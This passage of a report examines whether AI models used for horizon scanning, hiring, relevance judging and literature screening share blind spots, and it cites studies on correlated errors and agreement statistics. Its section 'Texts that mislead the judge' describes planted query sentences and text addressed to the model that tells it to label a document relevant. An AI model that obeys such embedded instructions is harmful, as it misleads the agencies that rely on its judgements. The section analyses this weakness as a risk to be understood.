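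When every agent misses an item, the agency's best remedy depends on why they missed it. If the agents share a habit that led them to overlook the item, a model with different training might catch it. But if every agent reads only abstracts, adding a different model won't catch a preprint whose abstract mentions only goats and whose important sentence is on page nine.

Tieman and Markou (2026) give a later estimate in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, based on 38 models, including GPT-5.6. Each model answered questions from ten benchmarks five times. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and counted only agreement beyond what this would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, average agreement on wrong answers was roughly 0.09 to 0.17, depending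 on how different the models' writing was. This is well short of a monoculture, but it suggests that two companies' models are not fully independent, even after allowing for tempting answers.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that make different mistakes. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, as one would compress a computer file. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share patterns of wording and order. Pairs of models with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much excess agreement on errors as pairs with the most. Similarity of meaning alone hardly predicted this agreement. An agency could use this test without an answer key, but the relationship was modest, and Tieman and Markou tested models without the search and other tools that agents have.

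Multiple-choice exams can also create false similarities between models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested 24 models and found that the largest pattern they shared, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, only a smaller excess remained beyond what overall skill explained. Scanning agents don't choose between lettered answers, so this overlap should not carry over to their work.

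### Who gets rejected everywhere

Hiring looks more like research triage, because a firm sorts many applications and sets most of them aside. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had decided independently, and 75% if they had all used identical rankings.

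Some of that 20% may be correct rejections, since every firm hiring a welder should reject an accountant's résumé. The simulation counts all rejections, whether or not they were mistakes. Kim and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with human ratings of 450 résumé–job pairs. The models' deviations from the human ratings were strongly correlated, with an average correlation of about 0.65 between pairs of models. However, human ratings of job fit are also subjective.

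In a version where each firm could hire only one person, firms did worst when they all used the same model and best when they used the latest model from each company. The latest models were more alike than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, as the theory of matching markets predicts.

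In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one supplier, pymetrics. Its software scored applicants on online games and did not use language models. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce.

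This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a supplier. The invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so differences in quality gave the 108 companies little reason to agree. Pymetrics' applicants differed in how they played the games, and good players should do well with many employers.

The shared supplier did not shut anyone out completely, either. When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a sample of 939 applicants, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people applying across related jobs would have needed 25 applications to cut their risk of being rejected for every job to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. If scanning worked the same way, 25 agencies with one supplier would give about as much protection as 10 independent ones.

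*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tests the fear of universal rejection against an opposite fear, model multiplicity, in which many models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, so the decision a person gets depends on which model a firm uses. Gorecki and Hardt ran 50 language models, both open and commercial, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The results gave some support to both accounts, but neither dominated. The models were similar, yet it was rare for a person to have no way to get a favourable decision. Changing the prompt produced some variety even with a single model.

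That result is less alarming than the 20% in Kim and colleagues' simulation, but the two are compatible. The number of people rejected by every firm depends heavily on how selective the firms are, how many firms there are, and whether a reworded prompt counts as another chance. Horizon scanning is often very selective, with an official reading perhaps twenty items out of thousands, so high rates of universal rejection are more plausible there than in a task where half the cases pass.

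### What post-training adds

Models could become alike when they first learn from text or later, during post-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared the two stages in ten open models from different companies, all released in 2025 or later. They tested a base version of each model, which only predicts text, and a post-trained version. They showed each version a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to call for interview. They asked 20 times about each pair, reversing the candidates' order half the time.

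A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival most of the time. For base models, 5.6% of candidates were in this position; for post-trained models, 17.3%. The rates for independent and identical decisions help put these figures and the earlier simulation in context:

| Setting | If independent | Observed | If identical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 simulated firms, randomly chosen models | 0.3% | about 20% | 75% |
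| Ten base models | about 1% | 5.6% | about 50% |
| Ten post-trained models | about 1% | 17.3% | about 50% |

The figures for Bone and colleagues' models are based on the assumption that each model rejects half the candidates, which is roughly the rejection rate when choosing between two similar people.

Most of the increase came from agreement about which candidates were better qualified. After post-training, the average correlation between two models' overall preferences rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.092. The candidates' qualifications also explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%. So the models became both better at the task and more alike, which is consistent with the leaderboard results.

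Post-trained models also picked up a shared bias against older candidates. They were 3.6% less likely than base models to choose them, and eight of the ten moved in that direction. Nearly identical candidates were excluded about 20% of the time if their graduation date suggested they were over 45, and about 14.5% if it suggested they were under 35. A model's judgement can therefore improve on average while becoming biased in a new way. An agent could similarly get better at recognising well-written outbreak reports while learning to discount short, badly translated ones.

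The result suggests that post-training is one cause of similarity, but the base models may just have been noisier. A base model follows instructions poorly, and random choices hide any tendency it shares with other models. Post-training might partly reveal similarities that the models had already learned from the same text. Bone and colleagues could compare the stages of post-training for only one family, AllenAI's Olmo, which comes with saved versions from each stage. In Olmo, the age bias came mainly from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. That stage also improved the judging of qualifications the most.

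Other evidence suggests that post-training makes models' mistakes more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to make the mistakes much more varied. Bone and colleagues point out that developers also draw on the same public collections of web pages and open sets of training examples, and suggest that firms build their own post-training data. For scanning, that would mean training a model on an agency's past judgements, which would add variety between agencies but also pass on each agency's habits.

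### Forecasts and borrowed biases

Some of the mistakes that models share may come from people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The answers were already known, but the models had no search tools. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

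The correlation of 0.77 between the three models' errors doesn't justify Spiro's description of them as one oracle with some noise. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0, and every forecaster faces the same outcomes. Two people who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would therefore have errors with a correlation of exactly 1. Part of the 0.77 must therefore come from events that were hard for anyone to predict. Spiro compares it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from other research, and the comparison is fair only if that research calculated errors in the same way.

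*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) deals with this better by testing numerical estimates. It gave 15 small models 529 questions that called for rough estimates of quantities. The errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. Averaging N answers whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers, so 30 such answers are equivalent to only about 1.65. Correlations between the models' average errors were still 0.60 to 0.69 after the analysis removed the general tendency for errors to vary with the size of the true number. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, which again suggests that changing supplier may not make errors much more independent.

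Spiro also tested whether people had picked up the models' bias. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecast just before the launch with its forecast from February 2023 or soon after. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth, and after adjusting for that he found no significant shift towards the models' answers. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. Three months was also a short time for forecasters to adopt a new tool, and Metaculus users had little reason to follow the models because their own forecasts were much more accurate.

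The crowd's forecasts already had similar biases to the models' before ChatGPT existed. On technology questions, for example, people overestimated the chance of an event by 25.0 percentage points and the models by 24.9. Across five subjects, the correlation between their biases was 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. This is plausible, since people wrote most of that text, but five subjects is a very small sample. On questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was −0.28, but the change was not statistically significant.

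If the models inherited their biases from people, replacing staff with agents might not create many new blind spots. But it could still remove the people who don't share the usual blind spots, such as the one team member who grew up on a farm and notices animal disease.

### From exam answers to missed documents

The exam results apply most directly to the step where an agent reads a document and decides whether it matters, because an exam gives the model the question. A scanning agent has to find the document first, and it may never see the goat preprint because it searched the wrong server or used the wrong words. The results may also apply to the search, since an agent can't look for a topic it has no information about, but none of the exams measured that.

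Tests of obscure knowledge are a better guide to how models handle weak signals than tests of school subjects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models with yes-or-no questions about ten features of each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions, or nearly 6%. In some cases they attributed a feature to a script that lacks it, and in others they failed to recognise a feature that it has, but only the latter errors resemble missing a signal.

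Studies of document triage need to measure misses and false alarms separately. In the made-up morning of 1,000 articles, the tool raised 35 false alarms and missed five articles. If two agents shared most of their false alarms but none of their misses, an overall measure of error overlap would still be high. That measure could also be low even if every agent missed the same five articles.

Measured on relevant documents alone, error consistency translates directly into joint misses. If two agents each miss a share m of the relevant documents, both miss

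m² + k·m(1 − m).

If two agents each miss 20% of the documents, both miss the same 4% when k is 0 and the same 8.8% when k is 0.3. The published exam figures can't be used directly in this formula because most of them measure agreement on particular wrong answers. A figure for pairs also isn't enough to calculate how much ten agents would all miss, which depends on whether every pair misses the same few documents.

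Hiring resembles triage in that places are limited, so a good applicant can lose to slightly better ones. But most hiring simulations give every firm the same résumés and similar instructions, whereas agencies have different sources, languages and duties. Gorecki and Hardt's results suggest that different prompts would add some variety to the agencies' choices, though not necessarily on the documents that everyone misses.

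## Do models judge relevance like people or like one another?

Once an agent has found the goat preprint, it still has to decide whether the paper matters. Researchers who study search engines have measured such relevance judgements for decades, and have recently tested whether language models make them as well as people do. The models do well enough to rank search engines but are less reliable on single documents, and in several tests they agree with one another more than with people.

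### Test collections and Cohen's kappa

A test collection lets researchers compare search engines without watching anyone use them. It has a fixed set of documents, a list of queries, and labels recording which documents people judged relevant to each query. Many of the best-known collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs.

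Nobody can label every document for every query. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, called pooling. Several search engines run each query, an assessor labels the documents near the top of their lists, and everything else counts as irrelevant. Pooling makes the labelling manageable, but it can overlook relevant documents that all the engines miss. If none of the engines retrieved the goat paper, the collection would treat it as irrelevant, and an agent would not be penalised for ignoring it.

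To compare two judges, researchers often use Cohen's kappa. It corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency, but it compares the judges' labels rather than their errors:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of documents on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own number of "relevant" labels but assigned them at random. Suppose an analyst and a model label the same 100 papers and each marks 30 as relevant. They agree on 20 relevant papers and 60 irrelevant ones, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would label a paper relevant 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and irrelevant 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values above 0.80 almost perfect.

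Kappa exposes a judge that never finds anything. On a morning when 98% of articles are irrelevant, a model that sets everything aside agrees with the analyst 98% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Like error consistency, however, kappa counts misses and false alarms together, as these invented results for 100 papers show:

| | Both say relevant | Only the model does | Only the analyst does | Neither does | κ |
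|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixed errors | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0.52 |
| Generous model | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Strict model | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 0.60 |

The two models have the same kappa, but the generous one gives the analyst 20 irrelevant papers to read, while the strict one rejects 20 of the 50 papers the analyst wanted.

### Good rankings from wrong labels

Early models were poor at recognising relevant documents. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC assessors on 90% of the documents they had judged irrelevant but only 50% of those they had judged relevant.

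Later that year, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, used feedback from real searchers to choose a model and a prompt, and found the resulting labels as accurate as those of human labellers. But in a test of GPT-4 on 3,000 pairs of a query and a document, most of the errors were relevant documents labelled irrelevant. Assessors agreed with 94% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 68% of its "irrelevant" ones. The model labelled 44% of the pairs irrelevant, compared with 33% for the assessors. These figures imply that it missed about a fifth of the relevant documents.

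Other researchers turned this method into an open tool called UMBRELA and tried it at TREC in 2024. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* that its labels could replace human labels for ranking whole search systems, and that adding human help brought little benefit. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) reports that the tool performed very similarly with DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but worse with smaller models.

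A ranking can be right even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. Suppose ten documents are relevant to a query, and one search engine finds eight of them while another finds five. A judge that rejects 40% of relevant documents at random will count about five for the first engine and three for the second, so the better engine still ranks higher. Averaging over dozens of queries makes the ranking more stable, but that doesn't help a health agency if the goat paper is one of the four relevant documents the judge rejected.

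The same is true of human labels. Parry and colleagues had eight search researchers relabel passages from a 2019 TREC collection. The new labels agreed poorly with the originals, with a kappa of about 0.3 for a choice between relevant and irrelevant. But rankings of search systems based on the two sets of labels were almost identical, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.90. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the same order.

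Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, found this combination with much newer models. Four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judged 812 Portuguese pairs of a query and a legal document. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and a Brazilian model, Sabiazinho-4, judged the same pairs in February 2026. Kappa was 0.32 to 0.53 between models and auditors, and 0.55 to 0.73 between auditors. Yet the models' labels often ranked 15 search systems much as the auditors' labels did, with a tau above 0.90 on two measures that reward putting good documents near the top. They were less reliable for ranking systems by recall, which matters most in scanning. Eight of the 15 systems were versions of one keyword method, so the test was less varied than the number of systems suggests.

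System rankings can change when models replace human judges. Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, had five models relabel two podcast collections. Tau was 0.79 to 0.85 for the 2020 collection but 0.41 to 0.62 for the 2021 collection, where the top system fell four to six places. The order of the best systems may change even when the overall ranking is similar. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found that model labels ranked the best systems unfairly and often indicated significant differences where human labels did not. An agency choosing between the two best agents on the market would face this problem.

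Soboroff (2025) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that when a model writes the relevance labels, no system can be measured as performing better than that model. A search engine gets no credit for finding a relevant document that the model can't recognise as relevant. If several suppliers tune their agents on labels from the same model, their products could therefore share its blind spots, even if they run on different models.

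### Agreement among models

Fröbe and colleagues put their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Large Language Model Relevance Assessors Agree With One Another More Than With Human Assessors*. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) found a similar pattern for counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts, in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. They had twelve open models, all released by early 2025, judge replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability, and compared the judgements with experts' scores.

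The comparison centred on OLMo 2 32B, one of the models that agreed best with the experts. In picking the better of two replies to the same post, OLMo had an average kappa of 0.107 with the experts and 0.390 with the other 11 models. In one test of coherence, its kappa was 0.214 with the experts and 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B. Both models matched the experts poorly, so they must have agreed on many answers that the experts' scores did not support. In the same test, OLMo agreed more with large models than with small ones. This resembles the pattern on the exam leaderboards, where more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

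The gap was smaller when the models scored one reply at a time, which is closer to what a scanning agent does. OLMo's average kappa was then 0.056 with the experts and 0.118 with other models, and it agreed more with another model than with the experts in only 50 of 124 comparisons. This is partly because several models gave every reply the same score, which reduces kappa to 0. The larger gap for pairs may also be partly an artefact. The experts had scored replies individually on coarse scales, which left about half the pairs tied, so a model that picked up a small difference counted as disagreeing with them.

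*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) also compared people with one another. When people and models marked graduate students' English writing, the people nearly always agreed more with each other than with the models. The models also agreed more with each other than with the people, and by a much wider margin, which suggests that the models were more alike than the people were. Both tasks involve judgements on which reasonable people differ, as they do about weak signals, though neither task is horizon scanning.

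### Too generous or too strict?

How shared errors affect scanning depends on their direction. In the Brazilian test, Fernandes and colleagues tried two prompts with each of the three models, and all six combinations marked fewer documents irrelevant than any auditor did. Of the documents that the auditors had unanimously rejected, GPT-5 mini rated nearly half at least partly relevant.

Researchers call it overrating when a model judges a passage to be more relevant than people do. Yu and colleagues measured it in four small open models, using web passages from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections. In yes-or-no judgements, the models wrongly accepted 19–45% of all passages and wrongly rejected 2–11%. Their average confidence was above 95% both when they were right and when they were wrong, so an agency could not catch the errors by sending only uncertain cases to a person.

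The low rate of wrong rejections understates how often the models missed relevant passages, because most passages were irrelevant. The reported error rates and kappas imply that about 27% of the 2019 passages were relevant. Llama-3.2-3B wrongly rejected 11% of all the 2019 passages, so it missed about 41% of the relevant ones. The same calculation for all four models in both years gives miss rates of 11–42%.

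Other models have been stricter. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested three models on Wikipedia articles that people had labelled in 2009 and 2010. The irrelevant articles were difficult cases that search engines had ranked highly. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini rejected many relevant articles, whereas the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted most of the articles it was given. The table shows these results with the earlier ones.

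| Model and material | Relevant items rejected | Irrelevant items accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, TREC documents | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4, TREC documents | about 20% | about 10% |
| Four small open models, web passages | 11–42% | 22–52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 6–10% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Wikipedia | 28–39% | 20–22% |
| GPT-4o mini, Wikipedia | 36–43% | 17–19% |

A model's strictness can vary with the material it judges. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), a study of matching images with captions, OpenAI's o3 was stricter on one dataset than on another under the same prompt. Where it was stricter, it missed about a third of the pairs that an expert accepted. An agency therefore can't infer from a published test how strict a model will be with the agency's own documents.

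For a scanning agency, a generous model mainly adds irrelevant articles, which a person can still discard. But if that person has limited time, the extra articles can cause them to miss relevant ones. On the made-up morning of 1,000 articles, suppose a generous model passes on 19 of the 20 relevant articles along with 200 irrelevant ones. Its recall is 95%, compared with the earlier tool's 75%, but an official who still reads only 50 articles, in no particular order, will see about four relevant ones. A good ranking would help, but when Yu and colleagues had models choose between a better and a worse passage, reversing the order of the two changed the models' choice in 24–45% of cases.

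### Right for the right reasons

A model can accept a relevant document without identifying what makes it relevant. The people who labelled the Wikipedia articles also highlighted the relevant passages, so Saha and colleagues asked the models to do the same and compared the results. In the 2009 collection, Llama highlighted more than half of the article about 81% of the time. Highlighting that much text made it unlikely to miss the relevant passage, but would not help an official find it.

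GPT-4.1 mini was more selective, but people had highlighted only 53–62% of the text it highlighted. It captured 67–84% of what people had highlighted, depending on the collection and the examples in the prompt. It marked up to 340 of the 4,858 relevant articles from 2009 as containing no relevant information.

The models did worst when the relevant material was scattered or was a small passage in a long article. The sentence about the farm workers in the goat paper is this kind of passage. A model might keep the paper but miss that sentence, and a test that checked only whether it kept the paper would count this as a success.

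Saha and colleagues improved GPT-4o mini's highlighting by putting better examples in the prompt, in which only a small part of the document was relevant. On passages that two models had handled badly, the share of its highlighted text that matched people's highlights rose from 25% to 34% in one collection and from 22% to 29% in the other. An agency could use past signals that first appeared as a single sentence in a long report as examples in the same way.

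### When people disagree

All these tests treat the human label as correct, but it is sometimes wrong. The podcast study offers the best evidence in the models' favour. TREC assessors had judged how relevant two-minute podcast segments were to search queries, and Mansour and colleagues had GPT-4o and four smaller open models rejudge about 18,300 of these query-segment pairs. In 826 cases, the assessor and the majority of the models were at opposite ends of a four-point scale. Three search experts then judged a random 22 of these cases. They agreed with the models about as well as they agreed with one another, and sharply disagreed with the original assessors.

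Twenty-two cases are few, and they come only from the most extreme disagreements. They support the models mainly when the models accept a segment, because most of the strong disagreements ran that way. All five models rated 1,248 segments as clearly relevant that the assessor had given the lowest grade, while the reverse happened only 39 times. If the experts were right, some of the segments that the models seem to overrate are relevant ones that a person missed. The 39 reverse cases look more like a shared blind spot, since models from five companies rejected something that a person valued. These cases are a tiny share of all the pairs but would be a larger share of the relevant ones.

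People also disagree with one another, often for good reasons. The four Brazilian auditors all agreed on only 54% of the pairs, and on 18% at least one said "relevant" while another said "irrelevant". One query asked for the rules of procedure, and both the court and its training institute have them, so auditors could reasonably differ over which documents to accept. Parry and colleagues describe two people who judged passages about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy. One imagined the searcher as a patient's sibling, and the other imagined someone with medical knowledge and rejected nearly everything.

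Some disagreement is just noise. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) points out that an assessor may rate a document very relevant, then rate similar documents lower after seeing a better one. Written criteria, like those used in systematic reviews, can remove some of the ambiguity.

For a group of agencies, though, human disagreement offers some protection. The auditors strongly disagreed on 18% of pairs, or 150 documents. If four auditors had each flagged whatever they found relevant, together they would have flagged all 150. Four copies of one model with the same prompt would mostly accept or reject the same documents, so if one copy rejected a document, probably none would flag it. A model can therefore match a typical person well and still be a poor replacement for four different people. Prompting it to take the roles of different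 readers might restore some variety.

### Texts that mislead the judge

Models can respond to the wording of a document as well as its meaning. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues added one sentence to passages that both people and models had judged irrelevant. When the sentence answered the query without using any of its words, most models gave the passage a middling grade and rarely the highest. When the sentence only listed the query's words, some models raised their grades almost as much. When it repeated the whole query, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were less affected.

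Word matching explains less of a model's relevance judgments in ordinary documents. Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between the words an irrelevant article shared with the query and Llama's estimate of the article's relevance (a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28). This is consistent with the experiments with planted sentences, since few ordinary articles repeat a searcher's exact question.

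A document can also contain text addressed to the model, such as a claim that the document is highly relevant or an instruction to label it so. A language model receives its instructions, the query and the document as one stream of text. It is trained to treat these parts differently but does so imperfectly, so a sentence in the document can affect the judgement as if it came from the user. A human assessor would probably find such a sentence odd and ignore it.

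Someone could use these weaknesses to promote a worthless paper or product. Hiding unwelcome news is harder because authors control only their own text, but it may not require any obvious trick. All four models in the study by Yu and colleagues tended to grade passages lower when they were shortened, even when the meaning stayed the same. A company that had to disclose a defect could keep the notice brief and avoid the words people would search for.

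One misleading text could affect many organisations because they all read the same public sources. If they also use the same model with similar instructions, a text that fools one agent will probably fool the others, and its author can test it on the public model before posting it. Using different models would give some protection, as the contrast between Gemma and Qwen shows. Without that variety, a planted report might trigger alerts at ten agencies at once, and each could mistake the other nine alerts for independent confirmation.

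## Which studies do AI screeners leave out of literature reviews?

Screening for systematic reviews is the best-measured form of research triage because review teams publish lists of the studies they kept. Researchers can give a model the same titles and abstracts and see which of the kept studies it rejects. Models often reject studies whose abstracts never name the topic or that only just fit a definition, and different models sometimes reject the same studies.

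The published list is an imperfect answer key. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, had missed on average at least 10% of the studies they should have included. If a model accepts one of the missed studies, a test may count that as a false alarm.

A narrow search can also make recall look better than it is. In *Screening for in vitro systematic reviews*, a mistake in the search returned thousands more records than the researchers intended. Their planned search would have found only 133 of the 319 relevant studies. People screening its results would have appeared to have a recall of 92.5%, but they would have found only about 39% of the 319 studies.

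### How 95% recall can mislead

Suppose 20 trials have tested whether a drug prevents deaths after surgery. Nineteen are small, with 50 patients on the drug and 50 without it. The other has 4,000 patients in each group. These numbers are invented:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it | Fewer deaths with the drug, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 small trials | 67 of 950 | 95 of 950 | 2.9 (0.4 to 5.5) |
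| One large trial | 400 of 4,000 | 400 of 4,000 | 0 (−1.3 to 1.3) |
| All 20 trials | 467 of 4,950 | 495 of 4,950 | 0.6 (−0.6 to 1.7) |

Recall counts every study equally, however much each one contributes to the answer. A screener that misses only the large trial has a recall of 95%, but the review will conclude that the drug saves lives, when there is no clear evidence that it does once the large trial is included.

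Evidence on how often screening misses important studies is limited and mixed. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites two tests of reviews in which one person screened instead of two. Conclusions changed substantially in three of six cases in one test and didn't change in the other. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* used a fixed set of rules for the first pass over 1,743 records. A second procedure recovered three eligible studies that the rules had missed, two of which were among the more consequential in the review.

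### Why models lose relevant papers

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where models and people disagreed. The study used six software engineering reviews with 1,044 papers in total. People, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini screened the papers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also screened those in one review. Each model received the title, abstract and criteria, without worked examples, and gave a decision and a short reason. At least two people agreed on the reference decisions in four reviews, and one person made them in the other two.

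Cohen's kappa between the models and the people ranged from 0.52 to 0.77. One of the six values, 0.71 for a review of generative AI in education, looks wrong. People included 8 of 100 papers and the models included 23, so kappa could be at most 0.45.

The reasons for the disagreements are more informative than the scores. Mäntylä and colleagues list 49 cases of lost evidence, but four of those were papers that people had overlooked and a model had caught. The other 45 had these causes:

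| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The model misread the topic or a criterion | 14 | It took a paper on using AI to generate tests for a paper on testing AI |
| It read a term too narrowly | 12 | It decided that Volvo Trucks was not part of the software industry |
| The abstract left out key information | 10 | A paper on estimating effort never mentioned expert judgement |
| The topic was not the paper's main focus | 5 | A paper covered software testing along with code generation and bug fixing |
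| It combined the criteria wrongly | 4 | It required every criterion when one was enough |

In a review of women's participation in open-source software, many of the models' errors were rejections of relevant papers whose abstracts didn't use terms such as "participation" or "contribution". Some of these papers were about people leaving projects or how contributors interacted, and human reviewers understood from the context that they were relevant. In a review of time pressure, a model didn't count security audits and user interface design as software development tasks.

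People screening papers are often lenient because they will read the full text later, whereas models tend to apply the criteria literally. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* reports the same pattern in medicine, where models tended to exclude more papers as the criteria became more complex. Relaxing the criteria in the prompt raised sensitivity to 98% (confidence interval 74% to 100%). But the researchers rewrote the prompt after studying the models' mistakes, so the gain may be smaller on new papers.

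### Would another model have kept them?

Some of these errors were specific to one model. Gemini sometimes gave a correct reason and then the wrong decision, probably because one exclusion criterion contained a negative: "The task studied is not a software development task." GPT-4.1 mini didn't have this problem, but it accepted papers that mentioned time pressure only as background, which Gemini correctly rejected.

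Changing the model helps less when the paper or the instructions are unclear. One abstract mentioned time pressure only in a vague sentence about how students develop skills. Human screeners kept the paper, but both models excluded it. The errors in combining criteria arose because the instructions didn't specify that meeting one criterion was enough, and another model with the same instructions could easily make them too.

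The published counts show more papers that both models missed. In a review of AI for software testing, the human screener included 31 papers, but the two models accepted only 21 different papers between them. Both models therefore rejected at least ten of the 31, and the reported kappa is consistent with 11. The counts and kappas are also consistent with one shared miss among the 15 relevant papers in the review of time pressure and one among the six in the review of expert judgement. These figures combine the two models' decisions, so they don't show how often each model missed a paper alone or whether the overlap was greater than chance.

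A larger test suggests that screening difficulty depends more on the review than on the model. In *SESR-Eval*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025) had nine models screen 34,528 papers that people had labelled for 24 software engineering reviews. Accuracy differed more between reviews than between models, and no model combined high recall with reasonable precision. Models with similar accuracy can miss different papers, but reviews that are hard for all of them would make them more likely to miss the same ones, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

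Some teams already rely on two models not making the same mistakes. For *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Large screened abstracts without seeing each other's answers, and a person settled their disagreements. This process catches a paper that one model wrongly rejects, but not one that both confidently reject. The team acknowledges in the methods section that the models' failures may be correlated, and treats agreement as a sign of consistency rather than accuracy.

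### Relevant studies near the bottom of the list

A model can also rank papers without rejecting any, which would save work safely if every relevant study ranked near the top. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) tested this on 25 recent Cochrane reviews. They repeated the reviews' database searches, which returned 144,120 abstracts. For each review, they gave GPT-5 Thinking the review's criteria and one example of an included study, and asked it to rank the abstracts.

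GPT-5 ranked 79% of the 535 main reports in the top 15% of abstracts and the other 110 lower. The lowest main report ranked below 89% of all abstracts. Supplementary reports, such as protocols and subgroup analyses, ranked lower overall, with 65% in the top 15% and the lowest below 96% of abstracts. Missing a supplementary report may matter less if the review includes the main report of the same trial.

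Sung and colleagues also tested ASReview, software that learns from each decision a reviewer makes. For ten of the reviews, they gave it three included studies to start with, then judged up to 500 abstracts in the order it suggested. They found all but 46 of the 419 included studies (89%) this way. Since 500 abstracts per review is about 6% of the total, ASReview could save a lot of reading for someone who can tolerate a few misses. The researchers conclude that a review meant to find every eligible study still needs people to read all the abstracts. They couldn't explain why some studies ranked so low. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

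*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports higher recall from a two-year programme in which AI systems, working under expert oversight, screened 20,594 titles and abstracts with a "practical sensitivity" of 89–98%. The systems also let through 11–32% of the irrelevant papers, so part of their advantage over GPT-5 may come from a looser cut-off. When they read full texts, they caught at least 99% of relevant papers but correctly rejected only 6–22% of irrelevant ones, so a person would still have to check nearly everything. The programme concluded that AI is a very strong assistant for experts but not yet an independent agent.

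### People miss studies too

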